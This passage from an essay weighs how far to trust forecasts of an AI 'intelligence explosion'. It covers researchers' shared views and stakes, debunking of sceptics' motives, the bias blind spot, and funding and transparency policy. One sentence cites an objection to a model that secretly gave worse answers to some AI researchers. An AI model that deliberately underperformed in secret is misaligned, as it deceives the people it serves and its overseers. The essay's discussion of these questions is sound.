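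The interviews do show why it would be a mistake to judge the claim by how many researchers believe it. Participants generally said that their colleagues thought as they did, so seven company researchers who agree do not provide seven independent opinions. Participants also described more scepticism in China, Germany and Britain than in Silicon Valley, although the evidence for this is thin. If moving from Berlin to San Francisco would change a researcher's forecast, some of her confidence probably comes from the people around her, and the same is true of a sceptic in Berlin.

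Company researchers have a stake in the answer, but that alone is not enough reason to ignore them. Ballantyne discusses a father who thinks his son gave the best performance at a school music contest. A stranger can reasonably discount his opinion, but has much less reason to if the father is a professional music judge trained to avoid favouritism. Company researchers know more about the work than outsiders do, but this knowledge does not train them to avoid bias, so their opinions still need some discount.

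### Sceptics' motives, and the charge of denial

Kahane points out that debunking arguments apply to both sides of a dispute. If an academic feared ridicule so much that he would have called an explosion impossible whatever the evidence, his denial isn't evidence against one. Suppose his denial had lowered a reader's odds of an explosion from 1:2 to 1:4. When she learns about his fear, her odds return to 1:2 and no higher, so exposing sceptics' motives isn't evidence for an explosion.

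Proponents also offer psychological explanations for their critics' doubts. Yudkowsky told Horgan that in trying to persuade people he was working against "a sense of eternal normality", the feeling that the present kind of civilisation is all that makes sense and will surely last. The remark is a little awkward because he had just objected to psychoanalysing opponents. But he had already given his technical reasons, and he offered the remark to explain why they failed to persuade people. A proponent who opens by claiming that critics are in denial has not yet given any reason to accept the proponent's own view.

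Ballantyne calls the worst version of this reasoning "dogmatic dismissal". A person assumes her own view is correct, infers that an equally well-informed opponent must be mistaken, and concludes that bias must be the cause. Anyone can use this reasoning against any opponent, so a person who relies on it need never change her mind.

He also describes research on the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see far more bias in others than in themselves. People judge others by their behaviour but look for their own bias by introspection, which rarely detects it. In one study, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

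Ballantyne compares the problem to flying a small aircraft at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's reasoning without her noticing. She needs an oxygen detector because she can't rely on feeling clear-headed. The nearest equivalent for a forecaster is to write down a dated prediction, and the result that would prove it wrong, before the evidence arrives.

Researchers can examine both sides in the same way. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the same tools to examine Kurzweil's forecasts and the criticisms of AI by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

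### Money and policy

Critics can accept all of this and reply that they care about more than whether the forecast is true. Talk of an explosion affects how governments and donors spend money and who writes the rules, and people's motives are relevant to both. Lanier's complaint about unpaid translators would be just as strong if r were 3, and so would Willison's objection to a model that secretly gave worse answers to some AI researchers.

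Horgan also told Yudkowsky that the fantasy distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky granted that this could be a real loss. If no explosion is coming, he said, the money spent on his institute's research could have bought malaria nets. If one is coming and nobody has learned to control the result, the children those nets would have saved might die anyway. He concluded that the choice depends on which outcome is more likely.

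He is right about critics who want to move the money because they think an explosion is unlikely. They are making a forecast and need evidence for it. But a funding decision depends on more than that probability. A donor who takes the danger seriously can still ask whether a particular project would reduce it, and whether the people recommending the project would profit from it. Discrediting a witness may also not change the decision much. In the earlier example, it lowered the probability from 33% to 20%, and a 20% chance of something so drastic would still justify some preparation.

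People who disagree about the forecast can sometimes support the same policy. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if a company crossed them. But almost all of them favoured making companies more transparent, and some suggested requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. People who suspect the companies of exaggerating have as much reason to want those reports as people who fear the companies are hiding an explosion.
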